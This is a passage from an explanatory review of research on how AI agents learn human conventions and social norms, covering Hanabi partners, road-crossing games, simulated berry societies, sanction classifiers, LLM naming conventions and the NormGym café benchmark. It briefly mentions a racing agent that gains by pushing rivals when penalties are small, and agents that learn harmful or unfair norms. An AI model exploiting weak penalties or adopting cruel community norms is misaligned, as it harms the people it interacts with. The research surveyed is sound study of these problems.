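Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. But 45 per cent of its games ended after three wrong plays.

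### Why other-play doesn't learn a custom

Other-play avoids choices that depend on an agreement, so it cannot discover which convention people have agreed on. In the corridor, left and right are mirror images, so other-play would swap them for the partner half the time, and every policy would score one half. An agent trained this way would have no reason to prefer either side, though a single observation of a resident would show it which side to take. The custom of opening in the upper right corner on the Go server KGS is just as arbitrary, so other-play could not discover it either.

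Other-play also assumes that the agent's partner reasons the same way it does. Hu and colleagues found their agent's use of colour hints easy to understand, but said it was not typical of seasoned players. A person who knows the usual conventions may read extra meaning into the agent's hints.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, tested what people think of such a partner. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They weren't told which was which. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes SmartBot as using common human conventions.

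The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. Many participants considered themselves experienced at Hanabi, which may have made them less patient than beginners with a partner that ignored the usual conventions.

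The comparison involved only two programs, which differ in many ways besides their conventions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a later study with 241 people, supports the broader point about scores. It found that a team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other programs. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about cooperation, based partly on data from 94 people who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based program and a learned one.

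### Learning from 3,079 games

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for agents with little human data to learn from. They collected nearly 150,000 games from the website hanab.live, where players follow written strategies called the H-group conventions. They released 3,079 of these games and used the full collection to build "human proxies", programs that stand in for human partners. The proxies first learned to imitate people, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play.

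Each agent played 1,000 games with the proxies, except the language model DeepSeek-R1, which played 100. A game with three wrong plays scored zero. These are the results for two players, where a lower prediction error means the agent was better at predicting human moves:

| Agent | Human games used | Average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
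| Best reply to an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation, then self-play kept close to it | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None | 9.91 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | Not tested |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The agent trained only by imitation was the best of these at predicting people's moves and the worst at playing with the proxies. One mistake can lead to positions that its training data doesn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. The released two-player games may make this worse, because an agent trained only on successful games learns little about recovering from a bad one. Those games average 23.4 points and none scores below 13, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports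 an average of only 17 for pairs on the same website.

Off-belief learning did best without any human data. In its simplest form, an agent acts only on the facts of the game and reads nothing into its partner's behaviour. The benchmark used a more advanced version. Its high score shows that an agent can play well with convention-following players without learning their conventions from them. Because the score comes from play with proxies, it doesn't show whether people would enjoy playing with the agent.

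More human data would help. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the "best reply" agent with an imitation model based on the full collection of human games, its score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost the same as the score of two proxies playing together. The difficulty is learning the conventions from about 2,000 games, although a person can learn them by reading a guide and practising for far fewer.

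DeepSeek-R1 received a written description of the conventions in one version of the test. Its two-player average rose by about 4.5 points, but more than half of its games still scored zero. With three players, the description made almost no difference (14.62 against 14.38), although DeepSeek-R1 outscored all the other agents tested. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same description.

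### Inferring how much a group shares

Hanabi players all want the same score. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues studied a game in which helping a partner means giving something up. At the University of Washington, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each person ran one side of a kitchen, cooking onion soup for points. The other cook, actually a program, had to walk much further for onions and asked for help. The participant could leave an onion on a bridge between the two sides, but doing so left less time for their own soups.

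In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a lot.

The agents learned from these first-round games by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The software guesses a reward, trains an agent to maximise it, and compares how often the agent and the people reach each situation. It then raises the reward for situations that the people reach more often than the agent does. After many repetitions, the agent behaves roughly as the people did, and the reward is an estimate of what the people cared about.

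On a scale where having onions in its own pot was worth 1, the agent trained on Latino participants valued the other cook having an onion at 0.27, and the agent trained on White participants valued it at 0.08. Oliveira and colleagues then put the agents in six kitchens with different layouts, without further training. In all six, the agent trained on Latino participants placed more value on sharing.

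They also tried a new task, in which an agent with a good income could donate money to a poorer one. The donor got a reward of 1 for each step in which it had money, and a learned reward of 0.27 or 0.08 for each step in which the other agent did. Running out of money brought a penalty of 1. Suppose a donation gives the other agent one more step with money but raises the donor's chance of spending a step with none by *r*. A step without money leaves the donor 2 worse off, because it loses the reward of 1 and takes the penalty of 1. Donating is therefore worthwhile when *r* is below 13.5 per cent for the agent that learned 0.27, and below 4 per cent for the agent that learned 0.08. As this suggests, the agent trained on Latino participants, which had learned the higher reward, donated more often.

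The agent applied what it learned about onions to money partly because the researchers had specified by hand that both were resources. Nobody has checked whether Latino and White people differ in the same way in the donation task. The cause of the original difference is also uncertain, because the paper reports that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too, and 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants.

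The learned reward also leaves out the most norm-like behaviour in the experiment. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. In Cristina Bicchieri's terms, people's willingness to share seems to depend partly on what they have seen others do. The agents learned only from the first round, and no feature in their reward records whether anyone has helped them. They learned how much a group gave on average, but not what made its members give more or whether they thought they ought to.

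### Three principles for crossing a road

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem much like the corridor, except that the two players have different amounts to lose. One controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for changing speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and then the driver loses a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150.

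Ninety-six people played 3,456 of these games. Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the players' combined score, looked for what distinguished the high-scoring ones, and settled on three principles.

The first principle is that the outcome should become predictable early. A network trained on the human games estimates the probabilities of three outcomes: the pedestrian crosses first, the car crosses first, or they collide. The uncertainty at each moment is

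−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. Added up over the whole game, a total below 5.27 marked the best interactions.

Yang and colleagues' second principle, value alignment, is that one player should claim priority while the other yields. They give each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (yielding), and the two angles should add up to about 90°. The name overstates what they measure, since the angle is calculated only from the players' speeds and the distances they have covered. Two players who each hesitate at 45° also add up to 90°, so this measure can't detect every deadlock.

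The third principle, advantage awareness, is that the player with the better starting position or speed should usually go first. The car also went first more often when the starts were even. This may not require a norm, because self-interest alone would make drivers bolder. If we ignore the cost of changing speed, a player ends up with 100 points by going first and 50 by yielding. A pedestrian gains by pressing on if the chance of a collision is below 20 per cent, while a driver, who loses less in a collision, can accept up to 25 per cent.

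### The language-model and reinforcement-learning versions

Yang and colleagues put the three principles into instructions for five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over from a person for two seconds at a time in recorded games, while the other player's movements stayed as recorded. Given only the rules of the game, three models raised the risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first. Given the principles, the same three had a lower collision risk than people and were about as likely to cross first.

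The instructions with the principles also gave the models running figures for uncertainty and both players' angles, which the other instructions left out, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra information.

For live games, small networks learned to imitate the decisions of one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and played against 24 new participants. The network based on the three principles achieved nearly four times the combined score of the one based on the rules alone, and 43 per cent more than pairs of people had. But it scored only 12 per cent more than a network based on a simple instruction to fear collisions, so that network must also have beaten pairs of people, by about 28 per cent. Most of the improvement over the rules alone came from avoiding crashes, which doesn't require much understanding of norms.

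Networks that imitated people did worse than the network with the principles. Of the imitating networks, the network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games, because its training data had no examples of how to recover when coordination started to fail.

The reinforcement-learning version compares two agents. The task-only agent got rewards for its own progress and score and a penalty for predicted collision risk. The other agent also got penalties for uncertainty above 5.27 and for angles that didn't add up to 90°, plus a reward for increasing both players' expected scores. Its predicted collision risk fell to about 5 per cent in training, compared with about 15 per cent for the task-only agent.

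In a tournament among ten programs, the agent with the extra rewards had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The task-only agent also scored fairly well, but its partners did badly. When it drove the car against an aggressive pedestrian, both players' scores fell to nearly zero.

This is good evidence that the new reward produced a better partner, but weaker evidence that the three principles were responsible. The reward formula has no separate term for advantage awareness. It also doubles the weight on collision risk and adds the reward for both players' scores. Either change could make an agent more considerate without the principles. An experiment that added one term at a time would help separate these effects.

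Yang and colleagues ran such an experiment with the language-model instructions. Advantage awareness added little when the models faced recordings of people, but a great deal when a network played against its own copy. Two identical agents need some difference between them to decide who goes first, and their starting positions provide one, just as the 0.9 lever does for two strangers.

### Does a coded principle count as a learned norm?

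In the road-crossing study, the researchers did much of the learning. They compared good and bad games, found the patterns and turned them into penalties. The agent then learned to avoid the penalties, as Gran Turismo Sophy did. People also learn some norms from explicit instruction, so an agent that is told a principle can still count as having learned a norm. The more important test is whether the agent could follow a different custom if it joined a different group.

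In a town where drivers always let pedestrians go first, whatever their positions, a language model with the three principles would still follow instructions to speed up when its car had the better start. It would break the local custom until someone rewrote those instructions. The reinforcement-learning agent might do better. If its designers retrained the outcome predictor on games from that town and let the agent practise with partners who behaved like the residents, stopping for pedestrians when it drove would make the outcome predictable and earn it more reward. The agent would learn from its partners who goes first, although its designers would have coded the value of coordinating smoothly.

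That would count as learning a convention, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents learn which side to drive on. It would not be learning a social norm, because Yang and colleagues chose their principles based on scores, not on which behaviour people thought was wrong. When a driver forces a pedestrian to stop, the game may be quick, predictable and high-scoring, but the pedestrian may still resent it. An agent driving the car would need evidence of that resentment, such as a complaint or punishment, to learn that it should have stopped.

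## Simulated societies that learn norms from punishment

Several groups of researchers have built simulated societies whose members learn norms by noticing what the others punish or avoid doing. The societies are tiny and the punishments crude, but researchers can rerun a society with one rule added or removed, which nobody can do with a real Go server.

### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

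In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put groups of eight agents, which learn by trial and error, in a small world full of berries. Berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. An agent that eats every five steps will have eaten about 20 other berries by then, so it can't easily tell which one poisoned it.

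Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world. The first has no taboos. In the second, an agent that eats the poisonous berry is marked by a change of colour that the others can see but it can't. An agent that hits a marked one receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The third version keeps this useful taboo and adds a pointless one, so that eating a certain harmless berry also leaves a mark.

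Punishing well takes skill. If the target has a probability *p* of being marked, the shooter's average gain is

15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 20

which is positive only when *p* is above about 57 per cent. An agent therefore has to learn to recognise the mark, then chase and hit whoever carries it. Whether eating a forbidden berry pays depends on how good the others have become at this. The berry brings 4 points and a hit costs 35, so even if we ignore the poison, an agent should leave it alone once the chance of a hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11 per cent.

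Only agents with one or both taboos learned to avoid the poison. After the early stages, their groups also earned more in total than groups without a taboo, even with the losses from punishment included. These agents first stopped shooting unmarked neighbours, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only after that began to avoid the forbidden berries.

Adding a pointless taboo to the useful one also helped for a while. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with only the useful taboo and 15 with both, and divided training into ten periods. The populations with both taboos earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. These populations also spent less time poisoned, and late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though two kinds were forbidden instead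 of one.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, so agents that enforce a pointless rule get better at enforcing the useful one. Compliance doesn't transfer in this way, because an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. Two taboos lead to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Once they punish quickly and reliably, an offender can much more easily connect the punishment with the berry.

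To see what individual agents had learned, the researchers put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from populations with both taboos were faster to punish and learned sooner to avoid the poison. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more often early in training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. A more direct test would start with agents that already know how to punish. If the pointless taboo helps by giving agents practice at punishing, it should not benefit these agents.

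An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison acts. The pointless taboo tended to help more when the world was more crowded or the poison harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven. The benefit was largest with eight agents, the number in the main experiment. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into shooting unmarked neighbours, which loses the group 55 points each time, but no population with both taboos did.

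In these experiments, the software determined which berries left a mark on the agents that ate them, and Köster and colleagues say they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing marked agents. The agents did not work out what was wrong or decide that it deserved punishment. If wholesome berries had left the mark, the same agents would have learned to enforce that taboo. Among people, punishing someone often leaves the punisher worse off, and the experiment does not explain why anyone does it anyway. Köster and colleagues suggest that people may punish partly because others punish those who don't.

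### What silly rules reveal about a group

The idea that pointless rules could be useful came from an earlier paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which calls a rule "silly" if one person's obedience makes no direct material difference to anyone else. The custom of opening in the upper right corner on the Go server KGS nearly fits this definition, but resigning a lost game does not, because it saves the opponent time.

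The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow, and keep finished arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. A program that learned arrow-making by inferring what arrows are for might skip much of this work. But villagers mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

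Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules give people information about their group. In their model, only some members punish violations. When an important rule is at stake, the potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, but they can see whether each bystander is a punisher, whether the rule at stake is important or silly.

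Suppose a member believes that 60 per cent of the group are punishers, on evidence equivalent to having seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If the next bystander is not a punisher, the estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and leaving the group starts to look sensible. If the member also sees nine encounters over silly rules, and six of the ten bystanders in total are punishers, the estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 60 per cent.

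The simulations used groups of 100. In one case, 60 per cent were punishers, but members had lost confidence that so many were. About three quarters of the groups with nine silly encounters for every important one survived, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 per cent were punishers, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Breaking up sooner was better for the members, because they had more to lose than to gain by staying.

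All this depends on silly rules reducing payoffs only slightly. In the model, punishers give up a small amount in every encounter to show that they are punishers. If they give up 0.02 each time and there are 19 silly encounters for every important one, a punisher loses 0.40 over those 20 encounters, while the victim in the important one can expect to gain only 0.20 (0.6 − 0.4). Groups like this collapsed quickly. Silly rules also did harm when members were already confident about their group, because they had little left to learn from the rules.

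A machine that can't tell silly rules from important ones may make poor choices when it can't follow them all, but a machine that ignores silly rules could also cause trouble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, without answering, whether many self-driving cars that ignored drivers' silly rules would make it harder for people to judge whether anyone still enforced the important ones. Silly rules have since become useful in experiments with language models, because a model can't have learned a newly invented rule in training. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them for this reason.

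### Learning what the group punishes

In the berry experiment, the software decided what counted as a violation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed this fixed list and let agents learn from each other's punishments. The process is a loop:

1. When an agent has another within range of its beam, it either fires or holds fire. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval.
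2. A public record stores what the agent saw just beforehand and whether it fired. All the agents learn from this record.
3. Each agent trains its own classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire.
4. An agent that fires when its classifier puts this probability at one half or more gets a bonus. If the estimate is lower, it pays a penalty, which was twice the size of the bonus in the main experiments. Holding fire brings neither.
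5. A hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards costs it 10 points and removes it from the game for a while. Agents therefore learn to avoid whatever draws fire, and this changes what later enters the record.

Agents get the bonus only for punishing in line with the group, but they still have a reason to behave well, because it spares them from being shot.

A detail of the training helps explain how a norm can grow out of very little. Agents usually hold fire, but Vinitsky and colleagues gave the two kinds of example equal total weight. Suppose agents fire in a share *m* of all scenes and in a share *q* of scenes of one particular kind. A perfectly trained classifier's estimate for that kind of scene is then

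(*q*/*m*) / (*q*/*m* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*))

which exceeds one half whenever *q* is greater than *m*. If agents fire in 1 per cent of all scenes but in 1.1 per cent of scenes with a grey agent, the estimate for grey agents is 0.52. An accurate classifier would therefore turn the penalty for shooting grey agents into a bonus. More agents would then shoot them, and the difference would grow. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a "bandwagon" effect of this kind, in which the group magnifies weak patterns from its early, nearly random behaviour.

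They tested the method in two games. In one, 16 agents share 384 berry patches, which they can replant as red, green or blue. Berries grow faster when more patches share their colour, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as a field split equally among the three. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one, while any other berry is worth 1. All of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and often turns grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting.

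In the other game, apples grow faster when agents clean one of two types of pollution from a river. Cleaning both types equally achieves nothing. In both games, agents have to share the work and agree on which work to do.

Groups with classifiers earned more than groups that used the same learning method without them, even after losses from punishment. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average. The agents aimed more at free riders and at agents planting the wrong colour. They fired about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the river game, so the gains did not come from shooting less.

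Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and shoot those who don't, their classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the custom becomes hard to change. The average berry is worth 1.5 points in an all-red or all-green field and 1 point in an all-blue one. An evenly mixed field grows only a third as many berries, worth 1.33 points each on average. By this rough count, a blue field yields more than twice as much as a mixed one, so a bad convention can be much better than none, which also makes it harder to abandon.

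The record doesn't separate shots fired as punishment from shots fired to drive competitors away from food, which is a serious flaw in a guide to norms. A classifier may learn from it that the group disapproves of standing near a ripe berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earliest norms were about as simple as this one.

They also had to stop training the classifiers partway through. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier loses its ability to recognise it. But once training stops, the classifiers can't learn to recognise new offences.

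Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves earned less than agents with the full public record, but more than agents without classifiers.

### Inferring rules from restraint

People can also learn a rule by watching others obey it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that do this without any punishment. Each agent assumes the others may share a set of rules and follow them while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up an easy gain, it considers that a rule could be the reason.

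Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a rule against taking apples from a neighbour's land. It sees a resident walk past such an apple. If the rule exists, the resident would leave the apple 95 per cent of the time, and if not, 50 per cent of the time. After five such observations, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of the rule at

0.1 × 0.95⁵ / (0.1 × 0.95⁵ + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.73

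If the newcomer then sees one theft, the probability falls to about 0.22. Without any thefts, it takes nine observations to pass 0.95, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a rule as learned.

How often residents would leave the apples without a rule (50 per cent) matters as much as how often they would with one (95 per cent). If residents dislike apples and would leave them 94 per cent of the time anyway, five observations raise the probability of a rule only from 0.10 to about 0.105. Restraint is evidence of a rule only when people are tempted to act otherwise. A thousand Go games without a taunt are therefore better evidence of a rule against taunting if the players had a chat window and reason to be annoyed.

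The agents therefore need to estimate what others would do if there were no rule. They plan from each resident's point of view, once with the rule and once without it, assuming that residents usually choose actions that serve them well.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's world has apple fields, private territories and a river that needs cleaning. Three residents followed five rules, some only for certain roles. For example, cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent polluted. A newcomer considered 68 possible rules and learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. However, the newcomer had a big advantage because its list already included all the real rules and it had a model of how the world worked.

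The newcomer also believed in many rules that didn't exist. By the end, it had learned 83 per cent of the five real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules came from coincidences. The residents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, and sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden at those levels. Others overlapped with real rules, because the method updates the newcomer's belief in each rule separately. A rule about a river that is 40 per cent polluted can gain support from behaviour that the 30 per cent rule already explains.

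The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's belief in the rule averaged only 0.4. The newcomer could not distinguish people who try and fail to meet an obligation from people who have none.

Prohibitions were also easier to pass on than duties. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced agents one by one with newcomers who didn't know the rules, a ban on taking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could see everyone following the ban all the time, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, so they sometimes gave up on a duty halfway through.

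Norms could even emerge among agents that started with none. Three such agents tried out some rules, took each other's behaviour as evidence and came to believe in the same ones, many of them silly. They needed no punishment because the researchers had given them a built-in aversion to breaking any rule they believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend this choice for machines by arguing that "we can often design them to want to comply with norms". This is reasonable for an agent joining a decent community, but the same aversion would also make it follow the norms of a cruel one.

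### Harmful norms and polite silence

None of these methods checks whether a norm is good. If players in a Go club jeered at anyone who resigned, an agent with a sanction classifier would learn to jeer too, and an agent that infers rules from restraint would treat resigning as forbidden. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for social scientists, since real societies have such norms too, but it is a serious drawback in a machine meant to behave well.

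Norms are also hard to learn from punishment in polite communities, where people rarely object to violations. Suppose an agent drags out lost games of Go, and other players object in 30 per cent of those games if they have a norm against it and in 1 per cent if they don't. One objection then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 30, slightly more than five observations of restraint did in the apple example. A game without an objection multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. If the players are so polite that they object in only 2 per cent of games when the norm exists, an objection only doubles the odds and silence barely changes them, so the agent could play for weeks without learning that it was annoying the other players.

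A lack of punishment can mislead the sanction classifier even more, because the public record counts every missed chance to punish as approval. If players object to stalling no more often than to anything else, the classifier does not flag stalling as wrong. An agent that also watched how other people behave could still notice that they resign when they could have played on. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose adding sanctions to their own model, where a punishment would be both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

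An agent would also have to learn how openly a community shows disapproval before it could interpret silence. Psychologists call the informal rules for enforcing norms "metanorms", and these vary a lot between societies. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations can work out general rules of enforcement and apply them to other violations. The simulated agents had a much easier task, since the beam was the only sanction and always meant the same thing.

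Communities can also punish people by giving them a bad reputation and refusing to help them. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) study a population whose members decide whether to help each other when helping leaves them worse off. A norm determines who earns a good reputation. Under a norm called image scoring, anyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, even if they were punishing a known free rider. A norm called stern judging instead gives a good reputation to those who refuse to help someone with a bad one.

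Pires and colleagues let a learning agent choose the norm for a whole population and reward it when people cooperate. In their early results, the agent can keep cooperation high, but it does worse when it sees fewer interactions. It can't tell people who help everyone from people who help only those with a good reputation until they meet someone with a bad one. Unlike the sanction classifier, this agent has an incentive to drop a norm that stops people from helping each other, because it is rewarded for cooperation. But the agent imposes its norms on the population, so they are closer to law than to custom.

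### Conventions among language models

Language models can develop conventions with each other without further training, using only a record of recent encounters. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

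Every population settled on a single name. Three of the four models did so by the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. The shared name is a convention in David Lewis's sense, since any letter would have worked as the name. It isn't a social norm, because both agents lose equally from a mismatch and neither has reason to blame the other.

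Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, an agent based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first turn, which is consistent with chance. After a match it nearly always kept the same letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The bias appeared on the third turn, so testing only the first turn would have missed it. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over all possible histories, the agent chose M 56 per cent of the time on the third turn, and further encounters turned this small lead into agreement on M.

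Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing name. Theories of social change predict that a committed minority can overturn a convention once it is large enough, and experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 per cent. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. In populations based on Llama 3.1, the agents abandoned the less favoured name even without a committed minority.

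These models date from 2023 and 2024, and choosing a letter is much simpler than deciding when to resign. The result still matters for communities made up largely of copies of one model, because all the copies share the same hidden bias. A custom that fits the bias may be almost impossible to change, but a single stubborn or malicious member could overturn one that doesn't.

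## NormGym: language models facing a hidden norm

The language models that agreed on a shared letter created their own convention, but a model that joins an established group has to work out the group's existing customs, usually without anyone explaining them.

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust future actions accordingly. They distinguish it from normative compliance, which means following a community's norms even when violations are unlikely to be punished, so someone who cheats without ever being caught may be very competent without being compliant.

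The essay's measure of competence compares the agent's average reward across many possible communities with the reward of an agent that already knows the norms. Its measure of compliance counts how many more punishable actions the agent takes than an established member would in its place. Perfect competence may be impossible, because a newcomer who can learn a rule only by breaking it has to be punished at least once.

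### A café with an unexplained rule

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have this competence. The model controls a newcomer in a simple grid world that represents a café, and scripts control the other agents. There are six to ten agents in all, each wearing an orange, green or blue shirt. On each step, the newcomer moves one square or waits. It has to reach a goal, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave.

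The café has one hidden norm, which applies to everyone. Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking it, but a red X then appears on the offender for one step, where everyone can see it. There are 50 possible norms in four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
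| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right |

Like the silly rules in the simulated societies, these norms are deliberately arbitrary.

An agent earns 10 points for reaching each of the two goals. It loses 0.1 points for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. A single violation therefore cancels the reward for the whole task, and no shortcut can make up for it, because avoiding even 100 extra steps saves only 10 points. Gran Turismo Sophy could sometimes gain by pushing a rival if the penalty was too small. Li and colleagues removed that incentive, so their test mainly measures competence rather than compliance.

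The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. One of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. After each step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm, which Li and colleagues call its belief, and how confident it is. The model then uses its last belief, without updating it, in three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. With 50 norms, that makes 300 test episodes. In each one, taking the shortest route breaks the norm, so a model can't succeed just by taking that route.

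In one queue, the agent being served stands at the counter, the next agent stands one step to its left, and the others wait in a straight line behind that second agent. A newcomer that takes the shortest route to the counter to order gets a red X. To avoid another, it has to notice where the others stand and in what order they reach the counter. In the test episodes, the other agents start in different places, and half of the episodes have a different layout, so repeating a memorised route won't work.

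Claude Opus 5 worked out the main part of a left-bending queue norm. It ended up believing that agents should join at the back, wait for the square ahead to become free and move up towards the counter. It also wrongly believed that the norm included a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of.

### Following a stated norm and inferring an unstated one

An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm. These are the percentages for the café:

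| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. The model can therefore follow most of these norms, but it mainly has difficulty discovering them. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3 per cent of episodes in unfamiliar places, so most of what it had learned applied beyond the café.

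Claude's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks. Each model learned each norm only once, and its three café tests of that norm all used the same belief. The 150 café episodes may therefore give little more information than 50 independent trials, in which case each score would have a standard error of up to 7 points. The paper has no scores for the newer models all three companies have since released.

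The human figure is not an average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues kept the best result for each. Suppose every attempt simply succeeds or fails, with a 41 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88

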